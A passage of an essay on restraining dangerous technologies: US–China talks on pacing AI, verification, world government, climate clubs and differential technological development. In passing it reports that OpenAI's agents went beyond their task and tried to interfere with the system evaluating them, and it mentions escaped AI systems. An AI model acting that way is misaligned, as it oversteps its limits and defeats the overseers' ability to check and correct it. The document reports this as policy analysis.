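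China has long refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Xi's statement before the meeting left out that condition, which may or may not signal a change in position. Trump told Fox News the same day that the Chinese would stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons, which he said was hard for him to do. The Arms Control Association also points out how easily earlier talks ended. Washington broke off a dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and China ended one with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan.

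### The proposals to pace AI

The current proposals to slow AI face the same questions with less experience to draw on. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 people had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked only for the tools for pacing. Over the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing to begin inside companies, then extend to agreements among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. According to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), written with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, the heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slowdown.

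None of this is binding. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies haven't agreed on what pacing means. It might limit what models can do, how much computing power is used to build them, or how companies divide their resources between old and new models. Some leading developers haven't joined, and if one company carried on, the world could face almost as much risk as if none had slowed down. President Trump has shown no interest in making pacing compulsory, and he might be able to use competition law against companies that agree to slow down together.

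Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, make the most specific proposals. They say the government could require companies to spend, say, 70 percent of their computing power serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, with auditors inside each company to check. That would leave 5 percent for everything else, including developing stronger models. Auditors might struggle to tell safety research from ordinary development, so companies would have to publish nearly everything the 25 percent produced. A company would then gain little by disguising ordinary development as safety research.

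They would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. Their example is a rule that companies must incur less than a 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below this limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent. If three companies did so independently, the total would be about 30 percent. A cautious limit would have to be far lower, and assessors have no dependable way to measure risks that small.

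Lifland and colleagues think that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal. Suppose the United States leads by six months and then halves its speed. If China carried on at full speed, it would catch up in a year. If half of China's progress came from copying, its speed would fall by a quarter and catching up would take two years. This reduces the disadvantage of slowing down first, but the United States would still lose its lead unless China also agreed to slow down.

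Some people suspect that the leading AI companies want pacing because it would protect their own position. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says it is fair to ask about this motive, but meeting the companies' researchers convinced her that their fear was genuine. She thinks their warnings have become much harder to dismiss since OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

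Sincere people can still propose rules that suit them. A requirement to spend 70 percent of computing power on customers would hardly hurt a company that already has millions of them, but it could ruin a newcomer trying to build its first competitive model. Permanent auditors would also cost a small company proportionally more. These are good reasons to exempt small developers, or to let somebody other than the leading companies write the rules, but they are weak evidence that the danger is invented. Rules can also be easier to pass when they profit the companies able to cause the harm, as happened with the makers of CFCs and the ozone treaty.

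### Inspecting an AI company

Amodei suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Leicht and Singer describe evaluators with access to internal models, records and communications. Without that access, companies can hide much of what they have built, which Fudenberg and Koh found could undermine pacing. But the access would expose nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. When the competitor is a foreign state and the armed forces use the same models, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off becomes severe. No one has yet found the equivalent of a covered warhead, something inspectors could count without learning how it works. Computing chips are the most likely candidate because they are physical objects made by few companies, but better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips.

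Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it isn't clear yet what is technically possible. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that compliance pays. In the earlier example, inspectors had to catch 60 percent of cheating. If a caught cheat also lost 5 through sanctions, compliance would pay when

4 > (1 − *d*) × 10 − *d* × 5,

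and they would need to catch only 40 percent. Penalties can thus replace some inspection, which is useful where inspection gives away secrets. The difficulty is to find penalties that China and the United States would really impose on each other, at a cost to themselves.

Wagman would also avoid negotiating a speed limit. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which work would slow or pause when the signs appeared. This has an advantage over an agreement to stop short of catastrophe, because governments can know whether they have reached a mark they chose, while nobody knows where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg's players failed when they didn't know their threshold. But each government would be promising to slow down just when a lead looked most valuable, and each would have an interest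 in concluding that the signs had not yet appeared.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's foreign ministry initially responded to the companies by describing Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to China's opposition to American efforts to hold back its economy, and think its position could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of danger in their own models.

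Two weeks later, Trump and Xi met in Washington. They agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI, set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

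In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

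After the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention a military agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders on the same trip that the United States opposed global regulation of AI.

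In early December 2026, the position was as follows.

| Subject | What the governments have announced | What they haven't announced |
|---|---|---|
| **AI incidents** | A direct channel for warnings | Who runs it, what triggers a warning and what follows |
| **Testing AI models** | An exchange of methods | A duty to test, or to act on the results |
| **AI in the military** | Human involvement in major decisions, according to Bessent | How it would work or how anyone would check |
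| **Nuclear weapons** | A three-way dialogue on risks | Limits or a timetable |
| **The pace of AI development** | Nothing | Any commitment to slow down |

The military pledge comes closest to a restraint, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. For example, a general who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is arguably involved in the decision. Audience costs can do little to enforce a promise this vague, because nobody at home could show that a leader had broken it.

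The warning channel is modest but useful. Each government gains by hearing quickly that an escaped AI system is an accident rather than an attack, so neither has much reason to cheat, and the channel needs no inspectors. The same is true of hotlines between nuclear powers. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

### Would China accept second place?

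An agreement on pace would have to account for the United States' lead. Salib and Goldstein argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal.

A simple example shows when this would work. Suppose that finishing ahead is worth 4, finishing level is worth 0, and finishing behind is worth −4. Suppose also that a race does an expected 2 in damage to each side and, without throttling, gives China a 30 percent chance of finishing ahead.

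| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pace, and the United States stays ahead** | −4 | 4 |
| **Both pace, and China is allowed to draw level** | 0 | 0 |
| **Race, with a 30% chance for China** | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| **Race, with a 10% chance for China because of throttling** | −5.2 | 1.2 |

China refuses to pace from second place because racing, even with a poor chance of winning, is slightly better for it (−3.6 against −4). Both countries would rather pace on level terms than race. If throttling cuts China's chance of winning to 10 percent, racing becomes worse for China than second place, so the threat of throttling makes it more willing to settle. But throttling also makes racing more attractive to the United States, which would then turn down a deal on level terms that it would have accepted before.

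China's refusal also depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. If the expected damage were 3 instead of 2, racing without any throttling would be worth −4.6 to China, and it would rather pace from behind. This is one reason the exchange of testing methods matters, since Chinese officials are more likely to believe evidence from their own laboratories than warnings from American companies.

States have accepted second place before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleships to 60 percent of the American tonnage, largely because the United States could have built far more ships in a race. Salib and Goldstein's threat relies on the same logic. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The most important word in Salib and Goldstein's argument may therefore be "permanently". China might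 accept a deal that let it catch up by stages, or that expired after a few years, even if it wouldn't accept a frozen ranking.

The United States is already throttling China, without offering a pacing deal in exchange. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. To turn these controls into a bargain, Washington would have to offer to relax them once China slowed down, and China would have to believe that the next president wouldn't reimpose them.

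## Ways to get the results of a single agent

Washington and Beijing can't rely on a bargain over AI chips, because no authority above them could enforce it. Assadi names three conditions, any of which could stop competition from determining the world's future. A world government, the obvious remedy, could ban practices that give a competitive edge but that almost nobody wants. A group of states could cooperate closely enough to do the same without a government over them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could live as it liked and ignore its rivals.

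### The chance that all three fail

If all three conditions fail, Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future, the kind that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Anyone who accepts this can put a lower bound on the chance of such a future by multiplying three probabilities:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

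Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 70, 60 and 80 percent. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 percent. The true chance could be higher, because each condition only makes it possible to choose. A world government might leave competition alone, or might not last. Assadi points out that even a world government that ruled for a million years would cover a tiny part of the time for which the Earth can support life. The bound must also be lowered to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. If that chance is 20 percent, the bound falls to about 27 percent.

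The chance of failed coordination has to be estimated given that no world government forms, because whatever prevented one, such as deep mistrust between the great powers, would probably make coordination harder too. Someone who put that chance at 60 percent in general might put it at 85 percent in a world too mistrustful to unite, which would raise the bound to 48 percent.

Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the danger, not to defend particular numbers. Someone who gives each condition an even chance has to accept a bound of 12.5 percent, and getting it below 1 percent requires being about 80 percent sure of each condition in turn. The weakest part of the argument is the premise that competition determines everything if all three fail. Countries already keep some costly preferences, such as strict rules on nuclear power, with only partial coordination and partial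 defence, so a lot of partial success might be enough.

### A world with one decision-maker

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, including taxes. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or an AI system that nobody could resist would all qualify. Bostrom also counts a world whose people had all come to hold the same basic values. Pettit would presumably not call such a world an agent, since nobody could make a promise on its behalf, but it might behave like one. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form.

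In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom gives a reason for wanting a single agent, or something close to one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass.

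Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

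| Kind of danger | Bostrom's example | What would contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people can cause it** | Easy nuclear weapons | Very effective policing in every country, and an authority that can make every country provide it |
| **Powerful states have reason to cause it** | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | An authority over states |
| **Millions of people each add a little** | Global warming several times worse than it is | Ordinary regulation, and an authority that can make every country adopt it |
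| **Nobody sees it coming** | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if anything |

In the last case, even a perfectly coordinated humanity would go ahead, because it would expect the benefits to outweigh the harms. That expectation could be wrong, and the mistake could be fatal.

The policing would have to be extreme. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and that no punishment would deter them. That is more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, at least eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but it might not survive eight releases of a pathogen that could kill billions. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software monitoring the feeds and officers checking them. He estimates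 that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP.

Bostrom does not recommend the tags, and he says he leaves most of the objections aside. He argues most firmly that a system that takes years to build would have to exist already, perhaps on standby, because a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger explain how to misuse it the next. But a government could also use a standby system against its opponents, and he concedes that building one could make oppression more likely.

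Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He wants policing and global governance because they could make it safe to carry on inventing, so his argument isn't really one for slower growth. Someone who accepts his vulnerable world hypothesis but thinks such an authority is impossible, or worse than the danger, has a much stronger reason to favour restraint.

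### Is a world state coming anyway?

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that a world state will form whether or not anybody aims for it. He says that people and states both want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and that they fight when others refuse. As weapons grow more destructive, fighting does more harm, and Wendt thinks this pushes the world through five stages.

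| Stage | How states treat one another | Why it doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
| **System of states** | As enemies without rights | The strong conquer the weak, or equals wear each other out |
| **Society of states** | As rivals who may exist but still fight limited wars | Wars become costlier, and citizens don't want to die in them |
| **World society** | As neighbours who settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has promised to help the victim of a rogue state |
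| **Collective security** | As allies who defend one another | Any state can still leave, rearm and attack |
| **World state** | As members who have given up the right to make war | Wendt thinks it does last |

The last step is the hardest, because great powers already have most of what a world state could offer them. Wendt replies that small states and armed groups will get ever more destructive weapons and keep demanding equal treatment, until it is safer for a great power to accept binding law than to refuse it. He guessed that this would happen within 100 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

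Vaughn Shannon's *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), published with a reply from Wendt, argues that human agency makes a world state far from inevitable. Wendt's argument also has more specific problems. He assumes that every setback will eventually lead to greater progress towards a world state, but a war with sufficiently destructive weapons might leave no survivors. Such weapons can also stabilise a world of separate states. The nuclear powers have avoided war with each other on the scale of the world wars for about 80 years, mostly through deterrence, and none of them has merged with a rival. Wendt explains well why a world state could be attractive, but he doesn't give good reason to plan on one.

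### Despotism that crumbles and despotism that lasts

In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, published in 1795, Immanuel Kant considered separate states to be at war unless they formed a federation, but he still preferred them to a universal monarchy. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He objected to its size, not to human wickedness, and wrote that even a race of intelligent devils could set up a state in which their selfish aims kept each other in check.

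Wendt replies that size matters less now that a message crosses the world in a second. He adds that a despotic world state would fail anyway, because its subjects would go on fighting for recognition.

The economist Bryan Caplan fears instead that it would not fail. In a passage that Assadi quotes, he points out that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no neighbours to show its people or its rulers a better way of living. It could stagnate without falling behind, and "avoid all change" is an easy rule for a nervous regime to follow. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that such a state will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this took a lot of guesswork. He also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government that proved a greater threat than the dangers it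 was supposed to meet.

Caplan himself observed in an earlier Econlib post (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, but this gives only limited reassurance about a world state. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, says such regimes have usually fallen through war, resistance or a failed succession. A world state would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Assadi mentions two technologies that could prevent a failed succession: treatments that stop leaders from ageing, and AI systems that preserve a set of goals indefinitely. He discusses them as ways for humanity to settle its own future, but a tyrant could use them too. However, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

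Kant and Caplan make incompatible predictions about how such a state would end, and neither has an example to support his. A world government could slow growth without being overtaken by rivals but, as Caplan's argument implies, the lack of rivals would also leave nobody outside to correct it. Bostrom says of a bad singleton that "all the eggs are in one basket". A totalitarian world government might even restrain growth more reliably than a democratic one, since stagnation would help keep it in power.

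### Who would be acting?

A world state would probably be a group agent by List and Pettit's test, just as France is, but that agent might not be humanity. Under a dictatorship, people would follow the state's procedures mainly because they feared prison, so most of them would be subject to the regime's plan for the world without sharing in it.

Assadi says humanity would count as choosing its future if "some group of humans" had once decided which goals to give the AI systems that ran it. By that standard, a dozen people could choose for everyone who will ever live, so preventing an unchosen future is a smaller achievement than it sounds. Bostrom similarly notes that, for the purposes of the vulnerable-world argument, one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

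A better test is whether the people who bear a decision had a say in it and can later reverse it. A world democracy would pass in part. With one vote per person, Australians would have about 0.3 percent of the votes, and India and China together about 35 percent. Australians who lost every vote on coal might feel ruled by foreigners, whatever the constitution said. Minorities inside countries have the same complaint, but they usually share parties and newspapers with the majority and can win on other questions. Wendt fairly replies that people already live under foreign power they can't vote out. He asks to whom the United States answered for the civilians it killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

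### Keeping promises without a world government

Assadi thinks encouraging states to coordinate may be more promising than promoting a world state. He distinguishes two obstacles to coordination that remain even when everyone is rational. The first is that governments hide how strong they are, so they can't agree on what each is entitled to. The second is that they can't commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide the territory 60 to 40 and avoid the deaths a war would cause, but the larger share would make the stronger country stronger still, and the weaker one has to worry that its rival will later take the rest.

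Money could solve part of the commitment problem. Jon Hovi and others have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance and lose the money if they break the treaty. This would supply the penalty that the two-country pollution game lacks. A more speculative proposal is for rivals to jointly build robots that would enforce their agreements. A 2015 programming contest described by Assadi is a reason for caution. The contest, run in partnership with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, asked entrants to write dishonest warhead-inspection software that would look honest to expert judges. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes.

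### Climate clubs and Europe's border charge

William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries that join the club agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from countries outside it. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, and it doesn't depend on how much carbon dioxide was emitted in making the goods.

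Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and modelled which of them would join a climate club. Without a tariff on non-members, no club that cut emissions much was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff, the highest he tried, wasn't enough to bring in that many.

If a country sells a fifth of its output to members, a 3 percent tariff costs it at most about 0.6 percent of GDP, so it will probably join only if the required restraint costs less than that. If each extra cut is more expensive than the last, as in the ten-country model, a carbon price four times as high brings four times the cuts at 16 times the cost, but the penalty for staying out doesn't grow to match.

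The European Union's carbon border charge is the closest thing in operation. Since January 2026, it has applied to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers owe the charge on goods brought in during 2026 but will not start buying the certificates to cover it until February 2027. The charge starts low because European factories still get many of their emissions permits free. In 2026, importers pay for 2.5 percent of emissions up to an efficient producer's level, rising to all of them by 2034. They pay in full for any emissions above that level from the start.

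Suppose that an efficient mill emits 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and that permits cost €75.

| | Charge on steel from the efficient mill | Charge on steel from a mill that emits 2 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| **2026** | About €3 a tonne | About €40 a tonne |
| **2034** | About €113 a tonne | €150 a tonne |

These charges can be large for a steelmaker but are a weak penalty for a country. If a country sells Europe €100 billion of goods a year, including €5 billion of steel from the dirtier kind of mill at €600 a tonne, the charge would cost it about €340 million in 2026 and €1.25 billion by 2034. A 3 percent club tariff on all its goods would cost it €3 billion.

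Importers can deduct from the charge any carbon price the producer has already paid at home, so a government that taxes its own steelmakers keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. In 2025 Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market, and Britain agreed to work towards joining its market to the EU's, which would exempt British exporters from the charge. The charge encouraged both moves, though each government also had other reasons. It also rewards individual mills for becoming cleaner, because importers can report a mill's own verified emissions. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's low estimate of what border taxes can do leaves out this benefit. However, a country can defeat the purpose of the charge by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

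Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also find that a true club would achieve far more than border taxes, especially if the United States, the EU and China started it together. That combination is hard to imagine today. A club also has to punish powerful outsiders, and the EU has been reluctant to do this even with its much milder border charge. Russia has challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization, and in August 2025 the EU promised Washington that it would work on applying the charge more flexibly.

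Clubs are suited to limiting a measurable by-product among countries that trade a great deal. But a government won't give up a dangerous technology to avoid a 3 percent tariff if it expects that technology to bring it lasting dominance.

### Cooperation without a centre

The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, had no such penalties. In the 1970s they were at risk of overfishing, and they agreed to limit the number of licences and to divide the water into numbered places, far enough apart that nobody reduced a neighbour's catch. Each licensed fisher drew a place by lot and moved to the next one each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers policed the system themselves, since anyone whose turn it was at a good place would notice if someone else had taken it.

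In her later work on climate change, Ostrom argued against waiting for a single global treaty. She recommended a "polycentric" approach, in which cities, regions, countries and companies each set rules for what they control, watch one another and copy what works. They often have their own reasons to start. A city that burns less coal, for example, has cleaner air.

Local benefits narrow the gap between separate and joint decisions but don't close it. In the ten-country model, each unit of restraint gave every country 1, and governments deciding alone provided a tenth of what they would have provided jointly. If each unit also gives 2 to the country that provides it, a government deciding alone counts a benefit of 3, while governments deciding jointly count 12, so separate governments provide a quarter of the joint amount. Ostrom acknowledged that her approach left problems such as leakage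 and free-riding. The approach suits restraint that neighbours can see and whose local benefits offset part of its cost. Relying on it to prevent the release of a pathogen would be reckless, because a single careless laboratory could release one.

Thomas Hale's *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020) argues that governments differ in how much they want to act, and that the first to act can make action cheaper or more popular for the rest. Suppose that switching to clean steel costs the first country 10, and that each country that switches lowers the cost for the next by 1. Ten countries expect private benefits of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The keenest country switches because its benefit covers the cost, which lets the second switch at 9, then the third at 8, until all ten have switched without a treaty. If the keenest country's benefit were only 9.5, no country would switch, but a subsidy of 0.5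 to that country would be enough to get all ten to switch.

Solar power has followed this pattern since Germany's early subsidies, and the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and the early 2020s. A good institution for this kind of problem helps willing countries start and invites the others to raise their pledges later, as the Paris Agreement does. Hale's argument applies to replacing something harmful, because substitutes get cheaper as people make more of them. Giving something up without a substitute doesn't get easier in the same way. With a technology that confers power, restraint can even get harder as more countries join, since each country that holds back may leave a bigger advantage for one that doesn't.

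### Defence strong enough to ignore rivals

Assadi's third condition would let a community restrain itself without anyone's agreement. For thousands of years the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. He suggests that the expansion of the universe might protect communities in the same way by carrying groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach, though that would take tens of billions of years.

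On a human timescale, an advantage for defenders mostly delays the danger. Suppose one of the two equal rivals described earlier stops growing while the other grows by 3 percent a year. If an attacker needs three times the defender's spending to win, the country that stopped is safe for about 37 years. If it needs ten times, the country is safe for 78 years, and if it needs a hundred times, for 156. Only a defence that no amount of spending can overcome would protect it for good. Nuclear weapons may come close, which is why North Korea can stay safe while being so much poorer than South Korea, but few people would want every country that gave up growth to acquire them.

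Strong defence suits people who want to live more simply and keep the benefits at home. It doesn't stop smoke or viruses from crossing borders. It could even make shared dangers harder to control, because nobody could force a country with strong enough defences to close a recklessly run laboratory.

### Agreement among the few who matter

Restraint may need far fewer participants if it aims only at a specific danger. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, largely because the material is so hard to make. When only a handful of states or companies can produce something, an agreement between them can be enough to restrain it. The US-China talks on pacing AI are based on the hope that this is true of AI. Bostrom suggests deliberately limiting the number of producers. For example, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine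 that makes it.

Such an agreement has to last as long as the danger does. If the cost of building a technology halves every two years, a project that costs $10 billion today will cost about $10 million in 20 years, and thousands of organisations could then afford it. The few who agreed at the start would need to slow the fall in cost or use the time to prepare. Bostrom thinks, for example, that researchers should not work on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy wouldn't be worth making bombs easier to build.

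Restraint by a few is less permanent and less fair than restraint by everyone. Everybody else must live with a danger they had no part in managing, and the few may use safety as a reason to keep a profitable technology to themselves. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has both faults. It let five countries keep their weapons in return for promising to negotiate disarmament, and other members have complained ever since that the five haven't kept that promise. But there are fewer nuclear powers than many people expected in the 1960s, so an unfair agreement among a few can still be worth having.

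### Choosing what comes first

Governments can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because a vaccine is more useful before a new pathogen appears than after.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 20, with a 2 percent chance of disaster in each year between. The chance of disaster over the ten-year gap is 18 percent. If governments delay the danger by two years and bring the defence forward by five, the gap shrinks to three years and the chance of disaster falls to 6 percent. If they instead halve the speed of all technological development, the danger arrives in 20 years and the defence in 40, so the gap lasts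 20 years and the chance of disaster rises to 33 percent. This is the state risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe, and it is a strong argument for steering growth wherever a defence is possible.

Steering also needs less agreement. One rich country can pay for better disease monitoring or cheaper vaccines without the consent of others, although it will tend to spend too little because most of the benefit goes abroad. Slowing the dangerous technology is harder, since a rival may keep developing it.

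The method works only if we can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous or, in Bostrom's picture, if the balls have textures that give some clue to their colour. Many technologies are useful for both attack and defence, and the people who profit from one have an incentive to describe it as protective. Steering also can't remove a danger for which no good defence exists, and it sets no limit on total output. Growth would be cleaner, but there might still be too much of it for someone who thinks the world already uses too much land and material.
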